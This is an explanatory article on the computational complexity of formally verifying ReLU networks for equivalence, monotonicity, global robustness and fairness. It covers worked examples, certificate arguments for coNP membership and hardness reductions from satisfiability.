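# The computational complexity of verifying equivalence, monotonicity, global robustness and fairness of neural networks

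## Networks, properties and complexity classes

Researchers in neural network verification try to prove facts about a trained network's output on every input in some set, including inputs that nobody has tested. Most work in the field concerns local robustness, which means that no small change to one particular input, such as a photograph of a stop sign, alters the network's classification. Many of the guarantees that people want from a network instead compare two runs, either of two networks on the same input or of one network on two inputs. Computer scientists call these relational properties.

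The need to verify these properties arises in ordinary situations. An engineer who replaces a large classifier with a smaller one wants to know that it picks the same class as the original. Wurm (2026) notes in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that regulation in credit scoring, insurance pricing and parts of clinical decision support requires that a risk score not fall when a risk factor rises. A bank that uses a network to grant loans has to show that the decision does not depend on an applicant's gender or ethnicity. These are all claims about every possible input, so testing a sample of inputs cannot prove them, which raises the question of how much computation a proof would take.

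### A network small enough to compute by hand

A feedforward network passes numbers through a sequence of layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a fixed function, the activation. In a ReLU network that function is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Output units may omit the activation. This does not lose generality, since z = ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z), so two ReLU units can always represent the value of one unit without an activation.

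Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes, gives an example with two inputs and three ReLU units:

N(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

On the input (4, 1) the three units have the values 3, 1 and 0, and the output is 3 + 1 − 0 = 4. On (3, 5) they have the values 0, 5 and 0, and the output is 5. The network computes the larger of its two inputs. The activation pattern, a list of which units are on (positive) and which are off (zero), shows why. At (4, 1) the pattern is on, on, off, and wherever that pattern holds, the output is (x₁ − x₂) + x₂ = x₁. Where the pattern is off, on, off, the output is x₂. Every ReLU network is an affine function (a weighted sum plus a constant) once its activation pattern is fixed, and the whole function consists of such pieces joined at their edges. A network with k ReLU units has at most 2ᵏ patterns.

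Bollig sets beside it a second network of the same shape, with weights that look more like the product of training:

M(x₁, x₂) = 0.24·ReLU(0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂) + 0.84·ReLU(−0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂) + 0.97·ReLU(1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂) + 0.07

Here M(3, 2) = 3.049 and M(4, 9) = 9.026, so M also seems to compute the maximum, at least approximately. Determining whether the two networks are equivalent, and in what sense, is an exercise in the notes.

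The weights in both examples are rational numbers. The proofs require this because an algorithm has to read the network as a finite string of digits. The inputs can be any real numbers. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) defines the size of a network as its number of units times the bit-length of its longest weight or bias. In the proofs, "polynomial time" means time bounded by a polynomial in the size of the problem, which is mainly the size of the network.

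### The properties in symbols

Here, ‖x − x′‖ is the largest difference between x and x′ in any one coordinate, class N(x) is the index of the largest output, R is the set of inputs that matter, and eᵢ is one step along coordinate i. In the table, ε has its two customary meanings. It bounds the change in input for robustness and the difference in output for equivalence.

| Property | Condition | What is free |
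|---|---|---|
| Local robustness at x₀ | for all x: if ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, then ‖N(x) − N(x₀)‖ ≤ δ | x |
| Exact equivalence | for all x: N₁(x) = N₂(x) | x |
| ε-equivalence on R | for all x in R: ‖N₁(x) − N₂(x)‖ < ε | x |
| Top-1 equivalence on R | for all x in R: class N₁(x) = class N₂(x) | x |
| Monotonicity in coordinate i | for all x and all t ≥ 0, with x and x + t·eᵢ in R: N(x) ≤ N(x + t·eᵢ) | x and one number t |
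| Global robustness on R | for all x, x′ in R: if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, then ‖N(x) − N(x′)‖ ≤ δ | x and x′ |
| Individual fairness on R | for all x, x′ in R: D(N(x), N(x′)) ≤ L·d(x, x′) | x and x′ |

A second version of local robustness, for classifiers, requires the class to stay the same, regardless of how much the output changes. Both versions specify x₀, so a verifier can compute N(x₀) in advance and treat it as a constant. This leaves only one run of the network to reason about.

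The three kinds of equivalence differ in strictness. N and M are not exactly equivalent, since N(0, 0) = 0 and M(0, 0) = 0.07. On the square where both inputs lie between 0 and 10, the gap between the networks' outputs is affine on each piece, so it is largest at a corner of some piece. This maximum is 0.853, at (10, 0), where N gives 10 and M gives 10.853. The networks are therefore ε-equivalent on the square for ε = 1 but not for ε = 0.5, although the errors at (3, 2) and (4, 9) are below 0.05. The engineer with the smaller classifier needs top-1 equivalence, which neither follows from ε-equivalence nor implies it. If a classifier's two highest outputs are less than 2ε apart, changing each by less than ε can swap their order. Two classifiers can also assign the same class to every input while their numerical outputs differ widely.

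The condition on the risk score is monotonicity. N satisfies it in both coordinates, but M does not. With x₂ fixed at 10, raising x₁ from 0 to 10 lowers M's output from 10.042 to 9.994. This drop of 0.048 violates monotonicity but is easy to miss in testing. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) treats a broader form, in which x and y both vary freely and the output must not fall whenever Ax ≤ Ay for a given matrix A. This form covers statements such as "if the first and third features are at least as large and the second is no larger, the score is at least as high".

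Global robustness asks for the local guarantee at every point at once. M shows how far apart the two can be. Take ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.15. Around (5, 5) an input change of 0.1 moves M's output by at most about 0.1002, so M is locally robust there. Between (9.9, 0.1) and (10, 0), which are just as close together, the output moves from 10.650 to 10.853, and global robustness fails. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, give the example of a controller for adaptive cruise control, whose actions should not change drastically between similar road situations wherever those situations lie. They locate the essential difference between the definitions in the number of variables: one input in the local case, two in the global one. (The table states global robustness for output values because the version for classes runs into trouble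 at decision boundaries, to which a later section returns.)

In individual fairness, d measures how different two people are for the purpose at hand, D measures how different their outcomes are, and L limits the ratio of D to d. This is a Lipschitz condition, and the smallest L that satisfies it is the Lipschitz constant. The loan case uses a related but strict condition, which Bollig states as requiring the same class for all x and x′ in R that differ only in sensitive features. Counterfactual fairness has a single free input, because the second input is computed from the first by changing the protected attribute and, where a causal model is available, whatever the attribute causes.

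The number of runs thus does not determine the number of free inputs. For a network with n input features, local robustness and equivalence have n free inputs, monotonicity in one coordinate has n + 1, and global robustness has 2n. The loan condition has n plus the number of sensitive features.

### Complexity classes, by way of networks

Complexity theory classifies yes-or-no questions by how the worst-case work of answering them grows with their size. The class P contains the questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time. "Is M(3, 2) greater than 3?" is in P because answering it takes only arithmetic. Equivalence and local robustness are also in P for networks without ReLU units. Such a network computes a single affine function, and Wurm shows that both questions then reduce to linear programming, which means solving systems of linear inequalities and can be done in polynomial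 time.

NP contains the questions whose "yes" answers have a short proof that one can check in polynomial time. "Is there an input in this box at which the output exceeds 5?" belongs here, and its general form, with linear conditions on input and output, goes by the name of reachability. Finding such an input may take very long, but checking one is quick. coNP is the mirror image, with short proofs for the "no" answers. "Does the output stay at or below 5 on the whole box?" is a coNP question, and one bad input refutes it. (A bad input might have infinitely many digits, which is a real difficulty; the next section shows how the proofs get round it.)

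Some questions about networks mix the two forms. A backdoored image classifier behaves normally unless an image contains a particular small patch, in which case it outputs a class the attacker chose. A network has such a backdoor if there is a patch such that, for all images carrying it, the output is the chosen class. Producing the patch is not enough to prove this, because the claim about all images is itself a coNP question. Questions of the form "there is ... such that for all ..." make up the class Σ₂ᴾ, and those of the form "for all ... there is ..." make up Π₂ᴾ. One example of a Π₂ᴾ question is whether every input has a small perturbation that changes its class. These classes form the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Complexity theorists believe that both are strictly larger than NP and coNP, although nobody has proved it.

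For ReLU networks, the logical form of a question gives an upper bound on its complexity class almost mechanically. Wurm derives this from a theorem that Sontag proved in 1985. If the quantifiers range over inputs and all conditions are linear, the bound depends on how often "for all" and "there is" alternate, and two "for all"s in a row count as one block. Global robustness begins with "for all x, for all x′" and local robustness with "for all x", so both belong to coNP.

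### Reductions, and what completeness means for a certifier

An upper bound shows that a problem is no harder than its class. Showing that it is as hard as anything in the class requires a reduction. A polynomial-time reduction from problem A to problem B is a fast procedure that turns every instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. Any fast algorithm for B would then give a fast algorithm for A, so B is at least as hard as A. A proof that a network problem is hard therefore starts from a problem already known to be hard and builds networks from its instances.

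The usual starting point is 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a formula can be set to true or false so that all its clauses, such as "X₁ or X₂ or not X₃", hold. Bollig presents a reduction from 3SAT to reachability. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the clause "X₁ or X₂ or X₃" becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃), which is 0 if all three inputs are 0 and 1 for every other choice of zeros and ones. For a negated variable, x is replaced by 1 − x. Adding up the clauses gives a network that counts how many of them are true. Because the inputs are real numbers, the network also has an output for each input x to rule out values such as 0.4. This output is ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x) − 0.5, which is 0 exactly when x is 0 or 1. A formula with k clauses is satisfiable if and only if some input makes the count k and all the other outputs 0. Building the network takes time polynomial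 in the length of the formula, so a fast algorithm for reachability would give a fast algorithm for 3SAT.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every problem in the class reduces to it. 3SAT is NP-complete, and by this construction reachability is too. Deciding whether every input avoids the bad outputs is the same problem with "yes" and "no" exchanged, so it is coNP-complete. In 2024 Wurm proved that exact equivalence, local robustness and global robustness are all coNP-complete for ReLU networks, with distances measured as in the table. Wurm proved the same for monotonicity in 2025.

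If a network lacks the property, there is a short proof of this that anybody can check quickly, such as the two inputs on which M's score drops. But not every network that has the property has a short proof of it, unless NP = coNP. Short proofs for one coNP-complete problem would, through the reductions, give short proofs for every problem in coNP, which would make the two classes equal. Most complexity theorists expect that they are not. This is a worst-case result, so some networks with the property can still have short proofs. For example, a ReLU network without negative weights is monotone in every input, and checking the signs of the weights is enough to prove it.

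The classification puts local robustness in the same class as properties that compare two runs, but verifying those properties may still take more computation, because complexity classes are coarse and a reduction may enlarge a problem by any polynomial factor. The standard way to verify a relational property, as Fukuda and colleagues describe it, is to make a copy of the network for each run and analyse the copies together. An algorithm that in the worst case goes through all activation patterns faces up to 2ᵏ of them for one network with k ReLU units and up to 4ᵏ for two copies. With 30 units, that is about a billion patterns for one network and a billion billion for two copies. Both problems can therefore be coNP-complete even when a machine can solve one but not the other in practice. Proofs and experiments each give part of the answer to whether comparing two runs is harder than checking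 one neighbourhood, and they do not always support the same conclusion.

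## Why a counterexample to these properties is easy to check

Membership in coNP requires a short proof of every failure, and the obvious candidate is an input, or a pair of inputs, that violates the property. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) used this idea in *Reluplex*, which presents a verification algorithm of the same name, to argue that reachability for ReLU networks is in NP. In a two-sentence argument in an appendix, they take an assignment of values to the inputs as the certificate and check it by feeding the values forward and testing the conditions on the output.

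### The missing bound on digits

The argument leaves out the length of the input. Inputs are real numbers, and a certificate is short only if its number of digits is at most polynomial in the size of the problem. Problems about real numbers do not always have short solutions. The equation x² = 2 has no rational solution. The chain x₁ = 2, x₂ = x₁², x₃ = x₂² and so on has exactly one solution, but writing x₃₀ takes more than 500 million binary digits. Ruling out such cases for ReLU networks requires a proof. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, pointed out that the Reluplex paper lacked one, although they saw no reason to doubt the result.

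They repaired the proof by using an activation pattern as the certificate instead of an input. The pattern has one guessed bit per ReLU unit, which marks the unit as on or off. Let z be a unit's weighted sum and y its value. The checker writes down z ≥ 0 and y = z for a unit guessed to be on, and z ≤ 0 and y = 0 for a unit guessed to be off. (A sum of exactly 0 fits both guesses, but y is 0 either way.) These constraints, the equations for the weighted sums, and the linear conditions on input and output form a linear program, so checking the guess takes polynomial time. A bad input exists if and only if at least one pattern gives a solvable program.

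The network M from the previous section can serve as an example. Suppose that both inputs lie between 0 and 10, and that outputs of 10.8 or more are bad. The pattern on, off, on leads to these conditions:

- 0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂ ≥ 0
- −0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂ ≤ 0
- 1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂ ≥ 0
- 1.0783x₁ − 0.9511x₂ + 0.07 ≥ 10.8

The first three conditions ensure that the guessed pattern is the actual one, and the fourth is the output condition, with M written as the affine function it equals on this pattern. The point (10, 0) satisfies all four, so three bits are enough to prove that M can reach 10.8. If the guess had been off, off, off, the output would have been the constant 0.07 and the conditions would have had no solution. Wrong guesses do not affect membership in NP, which requires only that some guess works.

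*Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022), an expanded version of the earlier paper, then supplied the bound that was missing in 2017. By a standard theorem, if a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one whose length is polynomial in the length of the program. This is because some optimal solution makes enough of the inequalities hold with equality to determine it. Cramer's rule then expresses each coordinate as a ratio of two determinants, which have only polynomially many digits. A short bad input therefore exists whenever any bad input does, so Katz and colleagues were right about their certificate.

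The repaired proof also shows that the difficulty lies in finding the pattern. Once the pattern is known, only linear programming remains, so for networks with a fixed number k of ReLU units, an algorithm can try all 2ᵏ patterns and still finish in polynomial time, however many inputs there are. Some verification tools encode the same bits as a mixed-integer linear program, in which each ReLU unit gets a variable restricted to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange note that this encoding needs, for every unit, a constant at least as large as any sum the unit can produce, and that in general such constants exist only if the problem bounds every input. Exact equivalence on all real inputs has no such bounds, but guessing the pattern still works there.

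### Strict inequalities

Linear programs normally contain only ≤, ≥ and =, but a counterexample to local robustness has to change the output by strictly more than δ. To handle this, each strict condition a·x > b is replaced by a·x ≥ b + s, where the new variable s is a safety margin of at most 1, and the program maximises s. The strict conditions can all be satisfied exactly when the maximum is positive, and the solution found then satisfies them. Sälzer and Lange use extra variables in a similar way because they allow every piecewise linear activation, including ones that jump at a breakpoint, where a value belongs to only one of the two neighbouring pieces. Wurm's 2024 proof instead relies on a 1998 result of Jonsson and Bäckström that systems mixing strict and non-strict linear inequalities can be solved in polynomial time.

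A guarantee usually consists of several inequalities, and a counterexample has to violate only one. For a network with m outputs, "no output changes by more than δ" means 2m inequalities, an upper and a lower bound on the change in each output. The certificate therefore also includes the index of the violated inequality, which adds about log₂(2m) bits.

### Two runs as one network

Nothing in the argument requires that the network be in one connected piece, so the two networks or copies behind a relational property can count as a single network. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, call this a product network, after the product programs that software verifiers build to compare two runs of a program. Linear conditions tie the two inputs, x and x′, together. For each property, a counterexample is a solution to the following conditions, in addition to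 the pattern and, where there is one, the restriction to the region R:

| Property | Tie between the inputs | Failure at the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| ε-equivalence | x′ = x | N₁(x)ⱼ − N₂(x′)ⱼ ≥ ε, or the reverse difference |
| Top-1 equivalence | x′ = x | N₁(x)ₖ is at least every other output of N₁, but N₂(x′)ₖ < N₂(x′)ⱼ |
| Monotonicity | x′ = x + t·eᵢ, t ≥ 0 | N(x)ⱼ > N(x′)ⱼ |
| Global robustness | −ε ≤ xᵢ − x′ᵢ ≤ ε for every i | N(x)ⱼ − N(x′)ⱼ > δ |
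| Individual fairness | −u ≤ xᵢ − x′ᵢ ≤ u for every i | N(x)ⱼ − N(x′)ⱼ > L·u |
| Counterfactual fairness | x′ = x with the protected attribute changed | the two classes differ |

Every condition here is linear once the certificate fixes the indices j and k. In the row for individual fairness, both distances are the largest difference in any coordinate, and u is an extra variable for the distance between the two people. L is a given constant, so L·u is linear. For counterfactual fairness, Wurm assumes that an affine map with rational coefficients changes the attribute. This assumption covers swapping 0 and 1 but not an arbitrary causal model.

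For the networks N and M, the second run adds little to the certificate. A certificate that they are not ε-equivalent for ε = 0.5 on the square from 0 to 10 keeps the pattern on, off, on for M and adds the pattern on, on, off for N. Where both patterns hold, N equals x₁ and the gap M − N is 0.0783x₁ − 0.9511x₂ + 0.07. The point (6, 0) fits both patterns and gives a gap of 0.5398, which is more than 0.5. The certificate needs only six bits for the units and one for the direction of the gap.

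Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, with 300 ReLU units each. Such a network has up to 2³⁰⁰ activation patterns, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and two copies have up to 2⁶⁰⁰, about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰. The certificate grows from 300 bits to 600 (75 bytes), plus a few for the indices. The linear program roughly doubles in size, so if solving it takes time proportional to the cube of its size, checking takes about eight times as long. Membership in coNP depends on the time needed to check a counterexample, however long it takes to find one, so a property remains in coNP when the network is doubled.

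The tools spend their time searching for counterexamples. In local robustness tests that Katz and colleagues reported in 2017, Reluplex took 24 to 239 seconds to find adversarial inputs near one point, and one pass through the network in exact arithmetic is enough to confirm any of them. Proving that there were none within 0.1 of another point took 14,560 seconds, about four hours. They encoded global robustness using two copies of the network side by side and could prove it only for small networks. They attributed this limit to the doubled number of ReLU units and to the search no longer being confined to a small neighbourhood.

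### The general form of the argument

The rule from the previous section, that the quantifiers of a property bound its complexity, rests in Wurm's 2026 paper on a description of the network in the language of real addition. This language consists of statements about real numbers built from sums, rational constants, comparisons, "and", "or" and "not". Variables may have constant coefficients, but no variable may multiply another. A ReLU unit with weighted sum z and value y becomes the formula

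(z ≥ 0 and y = z) or (z ≤ 0 and y = 0).

Joining the formulas for all units with "and" gives a formula for the whole network, and its length is linear in the size of the network. Writing out every pattern separately would take up to 2ᵏ cases. The formula avoids this by keeping each "or", and the certificate specifies which side of each "or" holds.

The property then determines the quantifiers. Global robustness means that for all x and x′ and all lists of unit values y and y′, if y and y′ are what the network computes on x and x′, and the inputs are within ε of each other, then the outputs are within δ of each other. The unit values are new variables, but the inputs determine them, so they can join the same "for all" block. By Sontag's theorem, deciding sentences of real addition with k alternating blocks of quantifiers is complete for level k of the polynomial hierarchy, Σₖᴾ if the sentence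 starts with "there is" and Πₖᴾ if it starts with "for all". A single "for all" block gives Π₁ᴾ, or coNP, and in this case the theorem amounts to the certificate argument. Sontag's completeness result concerns arbitrary sentences of real addition, so it gives only an upper bound for sentences that describe networks.

Wurm's 2026 paper is a single-author preprint, and he discloses that a language model, Claude, helped draft arguments, which he says he checked. This matters little for the membership lemma, because its coNP case agrees with the earlier proofs and the higher levels need only Sontag's theorem and a translation that a reader can check line by line. His result on uncertain weights, described below, is new and has no such independent support.

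### What changes with the activation function

The formula for a unit exists because ReLU is piecewise linear. If the identity is the only activation, there are no bits to guess, and each choice of the indices leaves only one linear program. Every property in the table, not only equivalence, is then in P. On unrestricted inputs, checking monotonicity in a coordinate only requires looking at the signs of its coefficients.

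A counterexample may be impossible to check exactly if the network uses the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The sigmoid's values at rational points other than 0 are irrational, so a checker cannot write down N(x) exactly, and Wurm points out that there may be no exact algorithm for comparing two outputs. The relevant complexity class is ∃ℝ, the existential theory of the reals, which contains the problems that reduce to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities with integer coefficients has a real solution. ∀ℝ contains the complements of these problems, just as coNP contains the complements of problems in NP. Wurm remarks that monotonicity and counterfactual fairness are ∀ℝ-hard for networks with the usual sigmoidal activations. This claim is less secure than his theorems because it depends on a network that outputs 0 everywhere exactly when the original problem has no solution,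 and he constructs such a network only for ReLU.

Hardness results give only lower bounds, and verifying sigmoid networks may be harder still. Hankala, Hannula and colleagues (2023) proved in *Complexity of Neural Network Training and ETR* that training sigmoid networks is equivalent to the existential theory of the reals with the exponential function added. Nobody knows whether any algorithm decides that theory. Their result is about training, but verifying sigmoid networks involves the same exponential function. Much of the difficulty comes from requiring exact answers. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) cites a result that an approximate version of reachability is NP-complete for Lipschitz-continuous activations, which include ReLU and the sigmoid.

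### What changes with the distance

The linear program also has to express distances. The largest difference in any coordinate (the ℓ∞ distance) needs only two inequalities per coordinate. The sum of the differences (the ℓ₁ distance) is harder to express when a counterexample has to make it large, because "the sum of |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| exceeds δ" splits into up to 2ⁿ cases, one for each combination of signs. Wurm adds the signs to the certificate, which takes n more bits, and checks the single inequality s₁(x₁ − x′₁) + … + sₙ(xₙ − x′ₙ) > δ. Wrong signs cannot make a false counterexample pass, because the sum they give is never larger than the true distance.

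Wurm's 2024 proof does not cover the Euclidean distance, which gives a quadratic condition. He expected this to raise the complexity from NP to ∃ℝ, but in 2026 he showed that it does not always do so. His example is inversion resistance, which he formulates as whether all inputs that lead to a given set of outputs lie within δ of one another. A counterexample is a pair of such inputs more than δ apart, so the Euclidean distance appears in only one condition. On a region bounded by linear inequalities, a convex function such as the squared distance either grows without limit or takes its largest value at a corner. Corners have short coordinates, so the problem stays in coNP.

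A similar argument appears to work for robustness with a Euclidean ball around the input and an ℓ∞ condition on the output. For a fixed pattern, the bad inputs fill a region with flat sides, and the point of that region nearest to a given rational point is rational and has a short description. Linear distances are thus sufficient for the certificate argument but not necessary. The approach reaches its limits when p is rational but not an integer, because comparing ℓₚ distances then means comparing sums of roots. Wurm leaves membership in coNP open for this case.

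### What changes when the weights are uncertain

In all the properties so far, the weights are constants and the inputs are unknown. A radiation-induced memory fault or an imprecise analog chip can make the weights unknown too. Each unit then multiplies an unknown weight by an unknown value, and a chain of d units can produce a product of d unknowns. The formula no longer belongs to real addition, and its solutions can have irrational or enormous coordinates, as in the earlier examples of x² = 2 and the chain of squares.

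Wurm proves that it is ∃ℝ-complete to decide whether some permitted input and some weights within given tolerances lead to a bad output. This holds even for identity units, for which every earlier question was in P. The proof encodes systems of equations of the forms a + b = c and a·b = 1, with all variables between ½ and 2. With the input fixed at 1, an edge with uncertain weight a produces the value a. To encode a·b = 1, the proof places a second uncertain weight q on two edges. One edge multiplies the value a by q, and the other multiplies the input by q, which produces q. Requiring the outputs to satisfy q = b and q·a = 1 gives the equation.

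The result holds even if the tolerances shrink like any fixed power of 1/P, where P is the number of weights. For ReLU networks, deciding whether every combination of permitted weights and inputs gives a good output (the safety question) is ∀ℝ-complete. But if each weight can take only finitely many listed values, the certificate can include the weights, so deciding whether a fault exists is again in NP.

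The known bounds are NP ⊆ ∃ℝ ⊆ PSPACE, where PSPACE contains the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Nobody knows whether ∃ℝ lies inside the polynomial hierarchy. Meiburg (2026), in *∃ℝ ⊆ CH*, claims a tighter upper bound, the counting hierarchy, which is built from problems about counting solutions. Meiburg says ChatGPT wrote essentially all of the manuscript, and researchers are still checking the proof. Even if it holds, it would not show that verification with uncertain weights is in the polynomial hierarchy. If a verification tool adds the weights as variables to a mixed-integer linear program, the program becomes non-linear, and no other polynomial-size encoding can restore linearity unless ∃ℝ = NP. Wurm's construction needs weights that the network uses on two edges, much as convolutional layers reuse weights on many. He leaves open the cases where every weight has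 its own tolerance and a single edge, and where only one weight in the network is uncertain.

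## Hardness of checking that two networks are equivalent

Chip designers faced the equivalence problem long before neural network researchers did. A Boolean circuit combines inputs that are 0 or 1 through "and", "or" and "not" gates, and two circuits are equivalent if they give the same output on all 2ⁿ settings of their n inputs. Complexity theorists have known since the 1970s that deciding this is coNP-complete. Hardness follows from Cook's 1971 theorem that satisfiability is NP-complete. A formula is unsatisfiable exactly when, written as a circuit, it is equivalent to a circuit that always outputs 0, so circuit equivalence is coNP-hard.

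The proof for ReLU networks follows the same plan, turning a formula into a network and comparing that network with the zero network, which outputs 0 on every input. Equivalence is in coNP by the argument of the previous section, so a hardness proof shows that it is coNP-complete. The difficulty is that a network can also take inputs such as 0.5, which represent neither true nor false.

### Why the simplest translation fails

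Every assignment of truth values to a and b satisfies exactly three of the four clauses (a ∨ b), (a ∨ ¬b), (¬a ∨ b) and (¬a ∨ ¬b), where ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". In Bollig's reduction, described in the first section, the literal a has the value x and the literal ¬a has the value 1 − x (a literal is a variable or its negation). A clause has the sum of its literal values, capped at 1. If both inputs are 0.5, every literal has the value 0.5 and every clause has the value 1, so the count of true clauses is 4 instead of 3.

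Bollig's reduction excludes this input by adding outputs that are 0 only if the inputs are 0 or 1. This works for reachability, which allows conditions on the outputs. Exact equivalence does not allow such conditions, because the two networks must agree on every real input. The network itself must therefore be built so that inputs between 0 and 1 do not break the reduction.

### The violation gadget

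Wurm constructs such a network in his 2026 paper and calls it a violation gadget. It starts from a 3-CNF formula, which joins clauses of three literals by "and". (A clause with two literals can repeat one of them, and the construction also works if it does not.) For a formula with n variables and m clauses, the network has four stages:

1. **Literal values.** If z is the input for variable a, the literal a has the value 2·ReLU(z − ½) − 2·ReLU(z − 1). This is 0 up to z = ½, rises in a straight line to 1 at z = 1 and stays there. The literal ¬a has the value 2·ReLU(½ − z) − 2·ReLU(−z), which is 1 up to z = 0, falls to 0 at z = ½ and stays there.
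2. **Clause values.** If s is the sum of the literal values in a clause, the clause has the value ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1), which is s capped at 1.
3. **The sum M.** M is the sum of all clause values. (From here on, M no longer means the example network of the first section.)
4. **The threshold.** The output is g = ReLU(M − (m − 1)).

The construction needs four ReLU units per variable, two per clause and one output unit, which can compute both the sum and the threshold. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses gives a network with 1,201 units.

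On inputs of 0 and 1, each literal's value is its truth value, and M is the number of satisfied clauses. If an assignment satisfies all m clauses, then M = m and g = 1. Otherwise, M ≤ m − 1 and g = 0.

For other real inputs, the proof rounds each coordinate to 1 if it is greater than ½ and to 0 otherwise. If the rounded assignment makes a clause false, then the input is at most ½ for each literal a in the clause and greater than ½ for each literal ¬a. In both cases the literal has the value 0, so the clause adds nothing to M. Each clause that the rounded assignment satisfies adds at most 1. So M is never larger at a real input than at the 0/1 input it rounds to.

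The four clauses from above show the difference between the two translations:

| Input (a, b) | a ∨ b | a ∨ ¬b | ¬a ∨ b | ¬a ∨ ¬b | M | Count in the simple translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| (0.8, 0.3) | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 2 | 3.4 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Every 0/1 input satisfies exactly three clauses, so M is at most 3 everywhere. With m = 4, the output is ReLU(M − 3), which is 0 on the whole plane. Without the clause (¬a ∨ ¬b), the assignment a = b = 1 satisfies all three remaining clauses, so M is 3 at (1, 1) and the output there is ReLU(3 − 2) = 1.

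In the satisfiable example, g is positive on only one eighth of the unit square, the triangle where a + b > 1.5. In general, g can be positive only at inputs that round to a satisfying assignment. If a formula with 30 variables has a single satisfying assignment, these inputs make up less than a billionth of the unit cube. A tester who compared g with the zero network on random inputs from the cube would almost certainly see no difference.

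The exact shape of the ramps matters little. *Computational Math with Neural Networks is Hard* (2025) gives a similar conversion that uses two units for each occurrence of a literal and two for each clause. Its ramp also stays at 0 up to ½ but reaches 1 slightly before the input does, so an input of nearly 1 has the same effect as an input of exactly 1.

### Exact equivalence

If the formula is unsatisfiable, g and the zero network are equivalent. If it is satisfiable, they differ at the satisfying assignment, where g is 1. Any algorithm that decides exact equivalence therefore also decides whether a formula is unsatisfiable, and exact equivalence is coNP-complete. Wurm's 2024 proof used a longer chain of reductions, which passed through global robustness. (For networks with only one hidden layer the problem is in P, as a later section explains.)

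The same gadget also shows why equivalence and local robustness are in the same complexity class. When every input is ½, all literal values are 0, so M = 0 and g = 0. Every 0/1 input lies at ℓ∞ distance exactly ½ from this point. If the formula is satisfiable, g reaches 1 at one of these 0/1 inputs, so an input change of at most ½ can change the output by more than ½. If the formula is unsatisfiable, g is 0 everywhere, so no such change exists. Checking local robustness around this point is therefore as hard as checking equivalence for the same network.

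Wurm also translates equivalence directly into local robustness. A merged network computes the differences N₁(x) − N₂(x) and N₂(x) − N₁(x) for every output and has one further output that is always 0. The original networks are equivalent exactly when no difference exceeds 0 on any input. If ties count in favour of the constant output, this is the same as the merged network assigning every input to the constant output's class, which is local robustness with an infinite radius. The translation takes linear time, but the resulting check must cover all inputs instead of the small neighbourhood that makes many local robustness checks feasible in practice.

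*The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) gives a second proof of hardness using the multicoloured clique problem, which is to decide whether a graph with vertices in k colours contains one vertex of each colour such that all k are connected to one another. An existing construction turns the graph into a network with one hidden layer. If the graph has such a set, the network's maximum is k + k(k − 1)/2, the number of vertices and edges in the set. Otherwise, the maximum is lower by at least 1. For k = 3, the maximum is 6 in the first case and at most 5 in the second. Adding one more ReLU unit with its threshold halfway between, at 5.5, gives a network that is 0 everywhere exactly when the graph has no such set. As with the violation gadget, the proof works because the maximum cannot lie between two whole numbers. It also supports the result independently of Wurm's lemma, which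 readers can check by hand.

The hardness proofs use networks built from formulas rather than trained ones, so they do not rule out that equivalence is easy for generic networks, whose weights satisfy no exact coincidences. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* treats the existence of generic weights arbitrarily close to any others as strong evidence that the problem stays hard for generic networks. For ε-equivalence on the unit cube, the violation gadget shows why. A tiny change to all the weights changes g only slightly on the cube, so its maximum stays near 0 or near 1 and a tolerance of ½ still separates the two cases. Wurm cites a related result by Soltanalian on exact verification of networks with random noise added to every weight and bias. No verifier that always answers correctly runs in expected polynomial time on such networks, unless randomised algorithms can solve every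 problem in NP efficiently. These results concern networks close to worst-case constructions, so they do not predict how hard it is to compare two classifiers trained on real data.

### ε-equivalence

Tolerating small errors does not make equivalence easier to check in the worst case. The gadget either agrees with the zero network everywhere or differs from it by 1 somewhere, so ε-equivalence is hard for every ε ≤ 1. Multiplying the gadget's output by 1,000 raises that difference to 1,000, so unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always distinguish two networks that agree everywhere from two that differ by 1,000 on some input.

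The first proof that ε-equivalence is coNP-complete came from Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, and it took a different route. Their starting point is reachability for a single network N. They construct a second network that computes N and adds an amount d* to the result. Each condition in the reachability problem has the form c·v ≤ b, where v is the input or the output. The construction of d* has three steps:

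- For each condition, ReLU units compute max(0, c·v − b + ε). This exceeds ε exactly when the condition fails.
- Further units compare these values in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, to find the largest, d_max.
- A last unit computes d* = max(0, 2ε − d_max).

If every condition holds, d_max is at most ε and d* is at least ε; otherwise, d* is less than ε. The networks N and N + d* therefore violate ε-equivalence at exactly the inputs that solve the reachability problem.

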